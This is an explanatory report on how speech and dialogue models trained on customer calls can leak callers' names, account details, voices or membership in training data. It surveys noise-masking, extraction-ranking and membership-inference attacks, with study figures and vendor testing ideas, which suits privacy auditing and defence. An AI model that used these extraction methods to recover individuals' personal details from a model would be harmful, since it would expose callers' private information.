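Under noise, the model wrote the exact name for 1.6% of clean recordings and 1.5% of harder ones, and some name for 10.8% and 13.8%. Under silence, it wrote the exact name for about 1% of each. These figures count a recording as leaked if any of five noise samples revealed the name, whereas the 2022 figures are averages, so the difference between the two attacks is larger than it looks. The researchers attribute the difference to the shorter training on transcripts, 10,000 steps instead of 100,000.

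The comparison with unseen recordings is weak evidence of memorization because there were only about 80 of them. The model recovered no exact names from these recordings, but if the true rate were 1.6% there too, it would still have recovered none about a quarter of the time. Better evidence comes from a second encoder, pretrained without the names. With that encoder, exact recovery nearly vanished, while the rate for any name barely changed.

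An attacker can improve his accuracy by discarding doubtful answers. Jagielski and his co-authors dropped transcripts that skipped the gap, and sometimes also required several kinds of noise to produce the same answer. The share of remaining answers with the exact name rose, but only to 8.5% for clean recordings and 7.6% for harder ones, both when silence filled the gap. (The paper's text mentions more than 12%, but its results table has no such figure for exact names.) The 8.5% and 7.6% figures use the best filter for each setting, which an attacker could not choose without knowing the correct names.

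If a vendor pretrains an encoder on Ruth's calls without transcripts and publishes it, the encoder may therefore still leak names, though this seems to be much rarer than when transcripts are used. Longer pretraining increased both leakage and accuracy. An encoder pretrained for 20,000 steps leaked 0.1% to 0.2% of names, but its word error rate (the number of word errors divided by the number of words spoken) was 8.7%, compared with 3.6% for one pretrained for a million steps.

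### Current models, and what they write over silence

Both studies predate 2025 and used read speech. No published study seems to have run noise masking, with matched unseen recordings, on a current speech recognition or audio language model. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) applies the idea to text, testing language models that can fill a gap using the words on both sides. One such model recovered 6.33% of email addresses from emails it had seen in fine-tuning when given the words on both sides, against 1.95% when given only the words before the gap. On unseen emails the rate was 0.11%. A masked name in the middle of a spoken sentence also has words on both sides, so this result is a reason to repeat the audio test on newer models.

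*When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026), the closest recent audio study, examines a different failure, in which a model replaces a spoken word with a similar-sounding one from its prompt or fine-tuning data. The study tested two audio language models, Qwen2.5 Omni and Phi 4 Multimodal, on 679 pairs of similar-sounding words, playing a recording of one word and supplying the other as text. With a suitable prompt, a model could write "Nexus", the name of a confidential project, when the speaker had said "Texas". Fine-tuning alone caused almost no leakage, but it made leakage through the prompt considerably worse.

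Call centres give models lists of customer names to help with transcription. If Ruth Calloway is on the list, a caller named Carraway could see "Calloway" on a transcript. This leak comes from the prompt, so removing the list stops it. The near-zero result for fine-tuning is encouraging, but the experiment used only two passes over synthetic speech and tested with clear audio, which gives the model far more information about a name than audio in which the name is masked.

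Speech recognition models can output training text when given only silence, so an attacker doesn't need to prepare anything. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used model, often writes words when nobody is speaking. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) describes a bug report in which Whisper transcribed silence as an Arabic credit naming a translator and as a German subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF. A user suggested that Whisper was trained on subtitled YouTube videos, where such credits often appear during the silent ending. If so, Whisper revealed a real person's name without any prompt, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data.

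*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 still produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, and for 97% of music clips. Whisper's own silence filter only partly prevents this. With the filter on, Whisper still produced text for 44% of a held-out set of environmental sounds in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

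Most of the text that Whisper produces from recordings without a voice is too common to expose anyone. On 4,421 real recordings of this kind, more than half of large-v3's outputs matched a published list of stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". But nearly 36,000 entries on the list had turned up only once, including one that resembles a used-car advertisement and gives the mileage. Zolkepli treats these entries as recognition noise and discards them. Some might instead be lines memorized from single recordings, but nobody has published a search of Whisper's training data that would settle the question.

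Recorded calls contain silences while the agent looks something up and music while the caller is on hold. A model trained on those calls would probably transcribe them as "thank you for holding" or the name of an agent who signs off thousands of calls the same way. Ruth's name occurs in only a few calls, so it is less likely to appear. A trainer can easily test for leaked names by playing hours of hold music to the model and searching the output for names in the training data.

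### Recognising the voice

Ruth's voice can leak without her words. A system that processes speech usually turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the sound, and some businesses keep embeddings believing they are safer than audio. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) tested four encoders designed to recognise general sounds such as alarms and coughing. Trained on one two-second clip from each of five speakers, a simple classifier identified the speaker of a new clip from its embedding with balanced accuracy between 43% and 72%, compared with 20% for guessing. The test used only 100 clips, and telling one caller apart from a million others would be far harder, but it shows that an embedding of Ruth's call needs the same protection as the recording.

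This leak concerns whoever is speaking when the system makes the embedding. Inferences that an audio language model draws from a voice also concern the current speaker. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 such models about speakers in more than 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures. Nine open models got gender right 93% of the time on average and almost never refused to answer. Their answers about income, education and health were much less reliable, although one model got income right 61% of the time. A bot that could make such inferences on a live call would be a privacy problem even if it had memorized nothing.

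Audio language models are poor at matching voices when simply asked to do so. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates from about 23% to 45%. This is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person, so guessing would give 50%. An attacker would do better to run dedicated speaker-recognition software on a stored embedding.

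Leakage of the training speakers themselves is clearest in models that generate speech. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuned three text-to-speech models on recordings of British and other English speakers. Using only the generated audio, they could tell whether a given speaker had been in the training data, with an AUROC above 0.80 in every setting and close to 1.0 in the best. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. An attacker cannot use this test to recover the voice of someone he has never heard. But a vendor that builds its bot's voice from call recordings should expect that a caller or agent who has other recordings of herself could find out whether her voice was in the training data.

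### Shared weight updates

Some organisations try to avoid collecting audio by using *federated learning*, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights. Those changes can still reveal information about the recordings. In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) reconstructed enough of the input from a single gradient, the raw adjustment that training computes, to identify the speaker. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) reports recovering both speech content and information about the speaker.

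An attacker may be able to infer a speaker's traits from a model's weights without reconstructing any audio. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three speech recognition models on one utterance from each speaker, then reduced each resulting model to simple statistics, such as the mean and range of each block of weights. They averaged these statistics over speakers who shared a known trait and assigned each new model to the nearest average.

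The method distinguished ages 18–24 from 35–44 with 94% to 100% accuracy, and native from non-native English accents with 80% to 100%. It detected dysarthria, a speech disorder, with 59% to 81% accuracy. For gender, accuracy was 46% to 64%, close to guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' original training data, which included plenty of men and women but few foreign accents. When they first fine-tuned one model on 137 accented recordings, accuracy at telling ten accents apart fell from at least 90% to at most 20%.

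The speakers in the age and accent tests all read the same sentence, so real calls would be noisier, and the age test had only 70 speakers. Each update came from a single utterance, so the results are weak evidence about a finished model trained on a million calls, which blends everyone's contributions. They are more relevant to a small clinic whose phone system sends its vendor a nightly update based on a dozen patients.

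### What changes on a telephone call

The audiobook results suggest that a stranger who wants Ruth's details would get little from noise masking, because he has no recording of her call. Someone with a redacted copy is in a much stronger position, because the bleeps already act as noise masks. Businesses bleep out names and numbers before passing recordings to contractors or researchers. If the vendor trained the model on the original, a contractor can play it the redacted version and read what it transcribes in place of the bleep. If the bleep is as long as the name, it also reveals the name's length, a clue that roughly doubled recovery in the 2022 tests. Bleeps of one fixed length would remove that clue, but training only on redacted copies is the more important fix because it keeps the bleeped details out of the training data.

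Masking is harder to do properly when a recording has two speakers. The agent may say "Thank you, Mrs Calloway" three times after the caller has given her name. A tester who masks only the first mention may find that the model copies the name from a later one, which would look like memorization. He needs to mask every mention or play a short segment that contains only one. The agent's script also helps an attacker, because "Can I take your full name, please?" is easier to guess than a line from a novel and marks where the answer begins.

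A traditional phone line removes the higher frequencies, which probably affects words and voices in opposite ways. The sounds that distinguish "s" from "f" become less clear, so a model relies more on which words are likely, and this favors surnames from its training data. Voices become harder to match. *Beyond EER* (2026) tested four speaker-recognition systems, whose equal error rates were below 7% in most conditions. On one dataset at 8 kHz, the usual sampling rate for telephone audio, the rates for two of them rose to 22.1% and 29.7%. Cai and colleagues also found that recordings rich in high frequencies were more vulnerable to their test. Calls made through an app often carry the full frequency range, so a vendor can't assume that all its recordings have this partial protection.

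Nobody seems to have published a noise-masking test on digits or spelled-out names. Exact recovery may well be rarer for numbers than for names, because a number has no easy, plausible-sounding substitute like "Havisham" and the model would have to produce eight digits correctly in a row. But an exact match would be far more convincing evidence of memorization. An attacker who already knows the last four digits can leave them audible and mask only the rest, which is a more realistic test than masking the whole number. For a surname that Ruth spells out, the tester has to mask the letters as well as the word, since "C, A, double L" reveals most of the name.

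The audiobook tests do not show whether a model would leak a repeat caller's details when given a new recording of that caller's voice. Ruth's three calls give the model three recordings of the same voice with the same name and number. In the 2022 study, almost all the leakage disappeared when a synthetic voice read the training sentences. That could be because the model needed the original speaker or because it needed the exact recording. The study could not separate the two because LibriSpeech has different speakers in its training and test sets. Ruth's former husband could cut "my account number is" out of an old voicemail, add noise, and try to make the model output her number, but this could work only if the model does not need the exact recording.

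A company that trains a model on customer calls can test whether it leaks details from them, because the company has several calls from the same people. It could train on some of these calls, hold back others by the same callers, and mask the same details in both, using several kinds of noise at both natural and fixed lengths. It should also test calls from people who never appear in training, and use at least as many unseen recordings as trained ones. The published studies used 80 or 111 unseen recordings, which is too few to detect leakage of 1% or 2%. At a million calls, even 1% could mean thousands of people.

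## Recovering callers' details from dialogue models

Noise masking is of little use to an attacker who doesn't have a copy of the recording. But an attacker may need only a chat window or a phone line to question a *dialogue model*, a language model fine-tuned on conversations to produce the agent's side. In January 2021, ordinary users of a South Korean chatbot found other people's private details in its replies without trying to attack it.

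### The Iruda case

The chatbot, Iruda, posed as a 20-year-old student. It drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Its developer, the startup Scatter Lab, had built it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. People had submitted those conversations to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, to get relationship advice.

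Iruda then gave app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers, as Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (2021). Scatter Lab said that its filtering software had erased real names but missed some depending on the context, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. However, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without trying to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers or addresses.

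The regulator also found that Scatter Lab had put about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a response database. Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a note on the decision in a Korean law journal, that Iruda replied by choosing one stored sentence and sending it. When the bot gave out an address, the model had most likely selected a message containing it, so the address came from the database rather than the model's weights.

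Iruda is therefore poor evidence that dialogue models memorize, though it is often cited for that. It does show that a system can reveal personal details simply by repeating stored text. A tool that suggests replies to bank agents could do the same by finding a similar old call and offering what the agent said then. If the old call was Ruth's, the suggestion might begin "Thank you, Mrs Calloway". A supplier could test the weights of such a tool, find nothing, and truthfully report that the model had memorized no callers. A buyer should ask whether the product ever sends or displays stored text from past calls, and who has cleaned that text.

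Scatter Lab leaked data by a second route. From October 2019 to January 2021 it published AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 place names, and details of the users' sex and relationships. Here too, the personal details were in a file published alongside the models.

On 28 April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law, made up of a 55.5 million won fine and a 47.8 million won penalty (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). Scatter Lab had argued that users consented by logging in to apps whose terms mentioned "new service development". The regulator held that nobody could have foreseen from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot. The "improving our products"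 clauses in call-centre contracts are at least as vague, and callers have not accepted any terms by logging in.

Four years later, on 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in a civil case that Scatter Lab had not obtained meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

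### Generating guesses and ranking them

Recovering a detail from a model's weights is harder than reading it from a stored message, and attackers usually do it in two steps. They first make the model produce many candidates, by repeating the same prompt or by following its most probable continuations. Most candidates will be wrong, so the attackers then rank them to decide which to believe.

Ranking candidate answers by probability alone favours those to which the model gives a high probability for everyone. Suppose an attacker wants to know which city Ruth lives in. He can score each candidate city after two prompts, one with her name and one without it. The probabilities below are invented.

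| Candidate | After "The home city of Ruth Calloway is" | After "The home city is" | Gain from her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |
| Houston | 3% | 4% | −0.4 bits |
| Dayton | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3 bits |

Dayton ranks last by probability. But Ruth's name makes Dayton eight times as probable, a gain of log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 3 bits, and doesn't change Chicago's probability. Dayton therefore ranks first by gain.

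A model can show a large gain without having memorized anything. A model that had never seen a call from Guadalupe Ortega might still rate El Paso as more likely after reading her name, and any model can guess that an email address contains its owner's surname. To separate such guesses from memorization, a tester runs the same attack on the *base model*, the model before it was fine-tuned on the conversations. Only the difference between the two results is evidence of a leak from the fine-tuning data.

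### What a booking bot retains

Bots that take bookings or fill in forms are the dialogue models closest to a call centre's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked one. A bot of this kind keeps a running record of what the customer wants, such as "Restaurant (food=Italian, area=centre)", and updates it at every turn. It uses the record to search a database, chooses an action and writes a reply. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

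loss = − log p(record | history) − log p(action | history, record, search results) − log p(reply | history, record, search results, action)

The customer's sentences appear only in the dialogue history, which is input, so the bot is never trained to produce them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot extract these sentences, so they tried to extract the record instead. The bot is trained to produce the record, which holds the same facts with labels.

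The study did not try to extract customers' words, so it does not show that they cannot be recovered. Szep and colleagues did recover some patients' names that had appeared only in a model's input. The conclusion also fails if the trainer counts callers' words towards the loss. The record is still the better place to look for callers' details. The model is also trained to produce the bot's replies, so if an agent reads an account number back to a caller, the number might be recovered from that reply too, but the study did not test this.

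The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MultiWOZ, a public set of 8,438 conversations about topics such as restaurants, hotels and trains. They trained only a small set of added weights, which limits overfitting and so makes the model harder to attack.

In the *untargeted* attack, the prompt was just "Belief State:", the label that comes before a record. When the bot generated its most probable continuation, it closed the record immediately and offered to help, so the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers at random and removed duplicates. With plain sampling, 14% of the distinct records were correct. The researchers then kept only the 100 with the lowest *perplexity*, a score that is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. With the best sampling method for each measure, 26% of records and 67% of single values, such as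 a restaurant's name or a departure time, were correct.

Those are the figures in the paper's introduction and conclusion, but they come from existing attack methods. The researchers' own ranking did better, with 42% for records and 76% for values. Like the Dayton example, it compares how probable the rest of a record is after the prompt with how probable it is alone, so that stock fragments no longer rank highest. It uses the ratio of the two log probabilities, while the Dayton example uses their difference.

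In the *targeted* attack, the attacker already knows part of a record and asks the bot to finish it. Someone who knows where a customer had dinner might try to learn which train she caught afterwards. The researchers took the openings of records from the training data, so the attacker's partial knowledge was exact. The bot completed thousands of training records. Among the top 100 after ranking, precision exceeded 70% for records and reached 100% for values in the best case.

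### How much of it is personal

Zhang and colleagues' scoring doesn't show whether any of the recovered details belong to a particular caller, which would matter more to her than precision. They count a value as correct if it occurs anywhere in the training data, so "Friday" and "Pizza Hut" both count. One real restaurant, the Yippee Noodle Bar, came up hundreds of times before they removed duplicates. They mention phone numbers in their conclusion as an example of an extractable value, but they don't break down the results by type, so readers can't tell how many of the recovered values were phone numbers and how many were restaurants.

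The figures for records also need careful interpretation, because a recovered record counts as correct if it matches part of a training record. With perplexity ranking, the correct records contained between one and a half and three details on average. One example, "Train (day=Friday, people=2)", is true of some customer in the data but would be true of somebody in almost any set of train bookings.

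The study also has no control, since the researchers did not run the attack on the base model or count how many of the recovered records also matched conversations left out of training. A bot that had learned only which restaurants Cambridge has, and that people often book for two, would score well on values without retaining anything about an individual customer. Learning such common values would also explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Schwarzschild and colleagues, who found almost no memorization of codes that the model could read in its input. The customers in MultiWOZ generally state their wishes in the conversation, so the bot can copy them from there and may retain mostly the common values.

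Zhang and colleagues' best reply is that harmless details become personal when combined. One recovered record describes an expensive restaurant, then a train from Cambridge to London King's Cross for two people. Someone who knew that a colleague had dined in Cambridge that evening might learn something from the rest of the record. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the sensitivity of each recovered record from 0 to 5, and human raters largely agreed with its scores. By this measure, their methods did about as well as the older ones, or better, at finding details that made a known record more sensitive. But the ratings estimate how sensitive a record would be if it belonged to someone, so they don't show that an attacker could tell whose it was.

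The bot's rankings also support the view that it learned common patterns more than individual customers' details. It ranked the correct next field first in 40% of cases when the attacker supplied a short opening and in 70% when the opening was long. It ranked the correct next value first in only 20% to 30% of cases, however much of the record the attacker supplied. The bot had learned that a day usually follows a destination, but many customers share a destination and travel on different days.

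Longer openings were less useful than expected. Precision for records fell as the attacker supplied more details, and rose again only when the opening contained more than six. The researchers attribute the drop to the variety of customers' choices and to turn-by-turn training, which repeats the early details of a conversation more often than the late ones.

As a remedy, they suggest training the bot to copy values only from the conversation, by randomly swapping or removing values in the history and the record together. A bot trained this way should leave a field blank when it has no conversation to copy from. They did not test this, but the OpenAI experiments with visible codes suggest that it could work.

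The most worrying part of the study for Ruth's form is the targeted attack, because her former husband knows the first two fields, her name and date of birth. He could enter these and let the bot continue the record to the account number. The MultiWOZ results show that a bot may continue such a record fluently, but they don't show whether it would give the right number.

### The right detail for the right person

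In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) counted an answer as correct only if it belonged to the person named in the prompt. They also ran the attack on the base model, which makes their figures easier to interpret.

The researchers began with real medical and legal questions from Reddit and their answers. For each question, they invented a person with a name, date of birth, email address, phone number and home city, then had a language model extend the exchange. In the added turns, the user might look for a nearby clinic or ask for help writing to a doctor. Each invented person appeared in about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations on average. The researchers made sure the identifiers appeared in the assistant's answers, because those were the training targets.

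In the medical conversation printed in full, a patient asks the assistant to put her date of birth, phone number and email address in a letter without giving any of them, yet the target response contains all three. This resembles a form with a customer number that came from the agent's screen rather than from the call. In other tasks, such as editing a draft letter, the user supplies the details and the model can copy them.

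The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for ten passes and attacked the version saved after the fifth, when the loss on held-out conversations was lowest. The attacker had 50 guesses per person to complete a sentence such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is". The table gives the share of people in the medical data whose true detail was among the guesses, before and after fine-tuning.

| What the attacker knows | Home city | Email address | Date of birth |
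|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Name and redacted conversation | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

In the medical data, an attacker with only a name found about 16% of cities and 16% of email addresses. Fine-tuning accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the result for cities and 8 for email addresses, because the base model had already guessed 11.1% of the cities and 7.9% of the addresses. Both were partly guessable because the researchers drew the cities from a list of American places and built the email addresses from people's names. In the legal data, the fine-tuned model found 36% of cities, more than twice as many as in the medical data, but the base model found 30%, so fine-tuning added only about 6 points.

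Dates of birth barely leaked. Eighty years contain about 29,000 dates, so 50 random guesses would succeed 0.17% of the time, and the fine-tuned model succeeded 0.19% of the time. When the researchers added the person's age and other background to the prompt, recovery rose to 1.5%, while the base model still recovered none. But anyone who knows a person's age has only one or two years of dates to choose from. Fifty random guesses from that range would succeed between 7% and 14% of the time, so this attacker would do better guessing at random than using the model.

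Knowing more about the conversation noticeably improved recovery of cities and email addresses. A redacted copy of the record roughly tripled the gain in cities, from about 5 points to 15. Given a summary of the patient's symptoms, at most two sentences long, the dialogue model recovered 20% of cities, 8 points more than the base model did with the same summary.

Knowing what the conversations looked like helped the attacker just as much. In one test, the attacker used a generic prompt about an ordinary headache, written in the style of the training data, in which the only true detail about the person was her name. City recovery rose from 7.6% before fine-tuning to 22.3% after it, almost exactly the rate achieved with the redacted record. The attack also recovered 21% of email addresses from the fine-tuned model. The generic prompt may work because it recreates the context in which the model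 learned the details. This is a concern for models trained on calls, because callers and the vendor's other clients know how such calls go. Ruth's former husband, for example, has probably called the same bank, so he could write such a prompt without having seen a transcript of her call.

### How far the result depends on the method and the model

Part of the increase over earlier attacks came from a better search. The usual method, *beam search*, extends a fixed number of partial answers one token at a time and drops the rest, so it can discard a correct answer that starts with an unlikely token. Furukawa and Oprea give the example of a model that assigns "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3", although "12/31" is more probable than "12/11". Their method, COVA, lets the pool of partial answers grow to hundreds before it prunes any. Given only a name, COVA found 15.7% of cities in the medical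 data, compared with 6.9% for beam search. For email addresses, the figures were 15.9% and 10.1%.

COVA also ranks answers by how much the person's name raises their likelihood, but only to reorder the ten most likely cities or the twenty most likely dates. It doesn't reorder email addresses, because a prompt without a name gives no useful comparison. The reordering can change which answers are in the first five but not which are in the first 50, so it doesn't affect the name-only figures of about 16%. With five guesses, the attacker found 2.5% of cities and 4.6% of email addresses.

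Larger models leaked more in a comparison of three sizes of Qwen2.5, in which the attacker had a summary and five guesses at each email address. Fine-tuning raised recovery by 4.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in the 14-billion one, but lowered it slightly in the 3-billion one. A supplier that moves its bot to a larger base model therefore cannot rely on a leakage test of the smaller one. Llama 3.1 8B leaked email addresses about as readily as Qwen2.5-7B, while DeepSeek-LLM-7B showed only small gains in recovery.

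The number of times a detail appeared, always below ten, had no consistent relation to recovery, although experiments with planted codes would suggest a clear effect. Furukawa and Oprea note that earlier studies found a strong relation at counts of up to 100 and accepted any memorized string, while their own test required the correct string for the named person. Most callers appear only a few times in a vendor's data, so these low counts are the realistic ones.

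The people in these tests were invented, which removes one doubt about earlier work on public emails, where the base model might have seen the same addresses before. But computer-generated email addresses follow stricter rules than real ones, so the results may not carry over to real addresses. The conversations were also written in tidy sentences, while transcripts of phone calls are untidy and sometimes contain errors. If a caller's email address was misheard, the transcribed version would be useless to a thief even if the model reproduced it perfectly.

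### What the attacker has to see

Both attacks rely on token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can make the bot continue a raw record and can read the result. Someone calling a booking line can do neither, because the telephone software wraps whatever the caller says in a customer's turn and the caller has no access to the bot's record. The researchers suggest that pieces of records might reach insiders through debugging logs, or outsiders through a monitoring interface left open by mistake. That is plausible, but someone who can read the logs may find customers' records there without an attack.

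Furukawa and Oprea tested a more ordinary form of access, the kind that another client of the vendor used by Ruth's bank might have. They fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that outsiders can reach only through its programming interface. The interface gives the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens and does not score text that the user supplies. The attacker could still run most of the search. With only a name and 50 guesses, he found 8.1% of cities, up from 2.9% before fine-tuning, and 13.2% of email addresses, up from 5.5%. The gain was about the same as for the open Qwen model, so limiting the interface to 20 probabilities gave little protection.

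There is less evidence about attackers who see only a model's text. Zhang and colleagues accept that such access matters but do not test it. Furukawa and Oprea come close to testing it in one comparison, in which they sampled answers from the fine-tuned Qwen model until they had enough different ones. An attacker could in principle do this without seeing probabilities. With only the name, sampling found 8.6% of cities, 4.0% of email addresses and no dates of birth in 50 guesses. These rates are at or below what COVA got from the base model, which was not trained on the data. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not sample from the base model in the same way, but it gives no sign of a text-only leak to an attacker who has just a name.

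An attacker might do better with a cleverer prompt. When the researchers put eight public pairs of names and email addresses before the question, sampling found 10.4% of the addresses. For cities, the same approach cut recovery from 8.6% to 2.3%. The idea comes from a 2025 attack by Cheng and colleagues, which needs only output text. However, they used it on personal details from public pretraining data, and an attacker can find related facts on the web to include in a prompt for such data. Attacks using only output text have also worked against commercial chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recall that ChatGPT, when told to repeat the word "poem" endlessly, eventually produced other text. These attacks show that extraction is still possible when probabilities are hidden, but not how much an attacker with text-only access would recover from a bot fine-tuned on a private set of calls. Neither 2026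 study measured that directly.

### The account number

No published attack covers the eight-digit account number, the detail that matters most on Ruth's form. Furukawa and Oprea gave their invented people phone numbers, insurance policy numbers and Social Security numbers, but attacked only cities, email addresses and dates of birth. An account number has no guessable part, and dates of birth, the most similar detail they attacked, hardly leaked. However, the planted request references in the OpenAI experiments reached maximum exposure after 16 appearances when the input did not show them.

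The difference probably comes from the prompt and the number of repetitions. The OpenAI team tested for each code after training on many identical copies, using the original training input without the code as the prompt. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker wrote his own sentence about a person who had been in two or three different conversations. Even with the redacted conversation, he found only 2.6% of dates of birth. Ruth's former husband is in a similar or worse position, since he has only text. A contractor who has the redacted transcript and an interface that returns probabilities is closer to the OpenAI team's position, and closer still if Ruth rang many times about the same problem.

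A vendor can test whether its model leaks callers' details because it knows their real account numbers. For several hundred callers in the training data, it can start a record with the name and date of birth, let the model continue to the account number, and count only numbers that belong to that caller. It should repeat the test with callers left out of training and with the base model. Besides these partial records, it should try prompts an attacker is likely to use, such as the bank's own opening questions. A second run using only the text a customer would see would supply the evidence the published studies lack.

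The report should also state how many guesses the attacker gets, since the published rates depend heavily on it. Fifty is reasonable for an email address, which the attacker can check by sending messages. It is too many if the attacker has to try each account number with a bank that locks them out after three mistakes. But an attacker who has a partial number from an old receipt can rule out most of the wrong candidates before calling the bank, so a correct number ranked fortieth is almost as useful as one ranked first.

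## Testing whether a particular call was used in training

Even if nobody can get Ruth's account number out of a model, knowing that her call was used in training may reveal something about her. If the call was to a bank, this reveals little, since most adults have a bank account. But if a debt collector trains a model on its own calls, a stranger who finds out that Ruth's call is in the training set learns that she probably fell behind on a payment. A call to a fertility clinic would reveal even more. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried an early version of the test on hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself private.

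Both strangers and a trainer's own auditor may want this test. The auditor already knows which calls went into the training set, and runs the test to see how much an outsider could find out. Anyone who can extract a detail of a call can also tell that the trainer used it, so if even very good membership tests fail, extraction is unlikely to succeed. Ruth, or a regulator acting for her, wants to catch a vendor that trained on calls without permission. She needs the right answer about one particular call, while the auditor can tolerate errors as long as he can count them.

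### Measuring the model's confidence

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the transcripts of its training calls, so this probability tends to be higher for those calls than for new ones. The simplest test gives the model a recording and averages the log probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the transcript. This average is the negative of the training loss per token. If it exceeds a threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the call.

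Clear recordings get high scores whether or not the model trained on them. For example, Ruth's crackling call, which was used in training, might score −0.25, while a stranger's clear call, which wasn't, scores −0.10. A tester comparing raw scores would pick the wrong call. The tester instead needs to estimate how much training raised Ruth's score, which requires a reference model built in a similar way without her call.

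Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much the reference model affects membership tests on text. They reran the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, after adding one randomly chosen document from each of several thousand matched pairs and leaving out the other. For documents that the model saw once, the best test without a reference had an AUROC of 0.566, where 0.5 is guessing. With an otherwise identical model as the reference, the AUROC rose to 0.767. Outsiders would not have such a model, but they could download the published version from just before that stage. Using that version as the reference gave an AUROC of only 0.603.

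An AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all recordings. A test that identifies one member in ten with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUROC of 0.55, and so does a test that is slightly better than guessing on every recording. The first test is a much greater privacy risk for the tenth it identifies. Researchers therefore also report the *hit rate*, the share of members a test catches, at a low *false-alarm rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. *VoxGuard* (2025), on speaker privacy, found that systems with similar average error can differ by orders of magnitude when few false alarms are allowed.

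A test can also have a high AUROC but a low hit rate. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, trained a speech recognition model on 300 hours of audiobooks for 60 passes, then tested whether they could tell its training recordings from other recordings by the same speakers. With access to the model's losses, their tests reached an AUROC of about 0.94 but caught only 15% to 24% of the training recordings at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This was the best case, because they had developed the test on the same model they attacked. When they developed it on a model with a different architecture, the best AUROC fell to 0.81 and the hit rate to 6%.

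### Tests that detect the wrong thing

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, for many published membership tests on text, simple classifiers could separate supposed members from non-members without using the model. They could do this because the two groups differed in other ways, such as when people wrote the documents. A membership test that does no better than such a classifier, called a *blind baseline*, gives no evidence of memorization.

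In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) extended this check to audio. They tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo, two open models with documented training data, on eight datasets. They took 1,000 to 2,500 members from each dataset's official training portion and as many non-members from its test portion. The model produced an answer for each recording, such as a transcript, and then scored that answer in 30 ways. A simple classifier combined the scores after being trained on recordings already known to be members or non-members, which a caller would not have.

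As blind baselines, the researchers trained three classifiers without access to either model. One used file size, duration and word counts, another used the words, and the third used general qualities of the sound such as pitch and loudness. The table gives the AUROC of the membership test on each model and of the best blind baseline.

| Dataset | Content | Audio Flamingo 3 | Music Flamingo | Best blind baseline |
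|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, online video | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | Talks | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | Company earnings calls | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| CochlScene | Everyday sound scenes | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.653 |
| Clotho | Environmental sounds | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
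| NSynth | Single musical notes | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.627 |

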